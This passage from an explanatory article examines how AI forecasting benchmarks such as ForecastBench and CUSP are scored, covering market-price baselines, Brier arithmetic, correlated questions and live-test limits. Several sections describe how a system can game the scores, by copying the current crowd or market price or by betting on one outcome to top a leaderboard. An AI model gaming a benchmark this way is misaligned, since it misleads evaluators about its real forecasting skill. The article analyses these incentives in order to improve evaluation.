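|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
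| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system of May 2026 | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by submitting the price itself as their forecast. The models were tested in simple set-ups, so the result doesn't show how a specialised system like Cassi's would do without the price.

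Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters had the strongest results, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus describes the market price as the one forecasters saw in their instructions, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so some of the 442 may have beaten the earlier price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the earlier price.

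*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and also found that leading models added almost no information to the price. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they joined. They had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A forecaster who sees the price can therefore still improve on it.

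A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. In one anonymous entry on ForecastBench, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree. Outside teams also don't publish their instructions or search results, which could show whether forecasts were copied.

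Whether a model copied the market matters most when the market is wrong. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how traders bet heavily that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. A model that followed the market would have made the traders' mistake. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and chose this example, but it shows why a model that copies prices can't replace the people who set them.

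Provisional scores reward copying even more directly. If the crowd currently says 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 gets a perfect 0 and a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.09. If the event then happens, the scores become 0.16 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model which looks up the current crowd forecast can get the best possible score on open questions. They recommend giving every system the market price and measuring how much each system improves on that price.

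### When most answers are easy

Suppose a live benchmark asks whether each of 100 things in Norhaven will change within a month, such as the mayor, the bus fare or the owner of the football club. Ten of them change. A forecaster who knows only that about a tenth of such things change, and says 0.1 every time, has a Brier score of

(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = (8.1 + 0.9) / 100 = 0.09.

The constant forecast's score of 0.09 is better than the 0.096 the superforecasters scored on ForecastBench in 2024. Always predicting no change, with a probability of 0, scores 0.10. If another forecaster narrows the changes down to 20 candidates and gives each of these a probability of 0.5 and everything else 0, the score is 20 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.05, which removes 44% of the constant forecast's error. The improvement from 0.09 to 0.05 measures insight into the questions, whereas most of the difference between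 0.09 and the 0.25 scored by giving every question a probability of 0.5 comes from knowing how rarely things change.

A forecaster who gives the true base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is largest when b is 50%, so an average Brier score gives little credit for skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions that have a 50% chance of yes and 50 that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only the base rates scores 0.149 overall. One who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.099.

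Checking calibration, meaning whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will win. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is more useful, yet looks worse calibrated because one in five favourites won instead of one in ten.

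Testers should therefore report a simple baseline forecast alongside the model's. For ForecastBench's market questions, the market price is a demanding baseline that most entries fail to beat. Subtracting the market's error from an entry's error on each question also keeps nearly settled questions from making every entry look skilled.

### Missing knowledge or failure to forecast?

A model may forecast badly because it lacks relevant facts or because it draws poor conclusions from the facts it has. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 results published from January 2024 to March 2026, mainly in leading journals and popular AI papers. It is a backtest, apart from a small set of open questions that they don't use to measure accuracy.

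For each result, the models had to predict whether somebody would achieve it by a given date, which of four approaches would work, or when it would appear. They also had to propose a method. On results from after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it got 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions right. The best models reached 52.6% on those questions, below the 57.03% that Wu and colleagues report for always answering no.

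That simple forecast may not be a fair comparison. Each yes-or-no score averages a model's accuracy on true results and on altered versions of them that nobody achieved. If both count equally, always answering no scores 50%, so the models were probably close to chance rather than below it. The questions are also very specific, because a language model wrote them from finished papers. One asked whether researchers would show that a particular kind of drug made morphine work better in mice without certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely by the deadline. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning was sensible for anyone who didn't know that the question came from a published result.

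To separate knowledge from forecasting, Wu and colleagues tested the models on 500 results without search, with search limited to information from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search. They call the improvement from the limited search the knowledge gap and the further improvement from unrestricted search the forecasting gap. When GPT-5.4 had to date results from after its cutoff, on a scale where 1 is the exact month, the limited search raised its score by 0.07 and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44.

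Part of the larger forecasting gap comes from uncertainty that nobody could have removed, not from poor reasoning. An unrestricted search can find the paper itself, and no forecaster could match that by reasoning better about older evidence.

To find out how much was avoidable, Wu and colleagues gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o for 100 results in AI. The people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and were also better at choosing the approach (67.0% compared with 40.0%). But the researchers recruited them after many of the results had come out and could only ask them to skip any they recognised. Even people who recognised none would have known more about recent progress in AI than GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. A live test would have put the people and the model in the same position.

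A live test would also help explain why all six models dated the results too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. Every result in CUSP had appeared by March 2026. A forecaster who rightly expects such discoveries to take anywhere from a month to five years will appear to predict dates that are too late if the test includes only the quick ones. Always guessing the average date of the later results scored 0.857 for the period after GPT-5.4's cutoff, compared with the model's 0.270, but calculating that average requires already knowing the results.

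One of the open questions avoids this selection. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that use computers, was 79.6%, and the models were asked to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. A single question can't establish a general tendency, but this one shows that the models' late predictions aren't only a product of how the researchers chose their questions.

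### One election, a hundred questions

Live questions can also depend on one another. Suppose Alder and Birch each have a 50% chance of being elected mayor of Norhaven. Before the election, a benchmark includes 100 questions about the following year, such as whether the town will build a tram line or raise parking fees. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving yes if Alder wins and a 20% chance if Birch wins.

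The honest forecast for every question is 0.5, but a forecaster who wants to finish first can instead answer as if one candidate were certain to win.

| Forecast on every question | Expected Brier score if Alder wins | If Birch wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 (bets on Alder) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 (bets on Birch) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Betting on one side scores worse on average than the honest forecast, but beats it half the time. If one team bets on Alder and another on Birch, one of them will almost certainly top the leaderboard, and the honest forecaster cannot come first. Honest forecasting gives the best expected Brier score, but a leaderboard gives teams a reason to maximize their chance of coming first instead.

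Paleka and colleagues work through a similar case with coins that share a hidden bias. They quote the winner of a real contest in 2022, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the probability of winning. They don't know whether any AI system does this and doubt that current models are consistent enough. But even if nobody intends it, when hundreds of systems lean in different directions, the one that happens to lean the right way will rank first and look better than it is.

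The 100 questions also provide much less evidence than their number suggests. In this example, any two answers have a correlation of 0.36. For equally correlated results, the usual formula for the number of independent results that would be just as informative is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of questions and r the correlation. Here that is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.36) = 2.7.

100 linked questions therefore count as fewer than three independent ones for telling the bettor from the honest forecaster. Another 900 questions about the same year would raise that number only to 2.8. Adding more elections would help much more. Over four separate elections with this many questions, a bettor is likely to finish clearly ahead of the honest forecaster only by guessing all four winners, which has a probability of 1 in 16. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods,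 with a new forecast date for each, so that one surprise can't decide every result.

Real questions are less closely linked, but the links still make results less certain than they look. The 2024 comparison with superforecasters used 422 forecasts from database questions, but many were forecasts of the same quantity for different dates. If a company's share price rises sharply in the first week, it may well still be higher after a month. All the superforecasters' answers also come from one round, less than four months before a US presidential election. Dominus calculated margins of error by redrawing individual questions at random, which treats the questions as independent. If many of them depended on the election, the superforecasters' lead over the market is less certain than those margins imply.

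The pace of AI progress also affects many forecasting questions at once. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A model that simply assumed faster progress would have done better on many such questions.

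### Slow to score, impossible to repeat

ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a system to its main leaderboard, though a preliminary ranking on database questions usually appears after about ten days. A database question can require up to eight forecasts, but only those for one week and one month ahead have come due by day 50. A new system's first ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it forecasts a year ahead. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* objects that developers have to wait days or weeks to learn whether a change improved their system.

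A live test also can't be run again. Once the outcomes are public, a later model has to answer the old questions as a backtest, with the risk that it remembers the outcomes or finds them by searching, or answer new questions that may be harder or easier. Even the published scores of old forecasts can change. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their 2024 forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions. Those questions had become harder. A system that scored 78 in August would therefore have beaten the superforecasters' August score but not their April score.

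The forecasts remain useful after the contest is over. By August 2026, ForecastBench had published 2,065 sets of forecasts from 33 rounds, along with the questions and outcomes. Zhang and Stadie could use archived forecasts as a control for GPT-5.5 because dated forecasts can't be revised with hindsight. Researchers can also use the archive to answer questions its creators hadn't planned to answer, as Dominus did with the market prices.

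The archive would be more useful if it also recorded what each system had read. A forecast of 0.36 next to a market price of 36% could be copied from the market or reached independently. If teams had to submit their instructions and search results with each forecast, researchers could at least identify the systems that had seen the price. They could also give later models the same saved pages, though they couldn't remove what those models had since learned in training.
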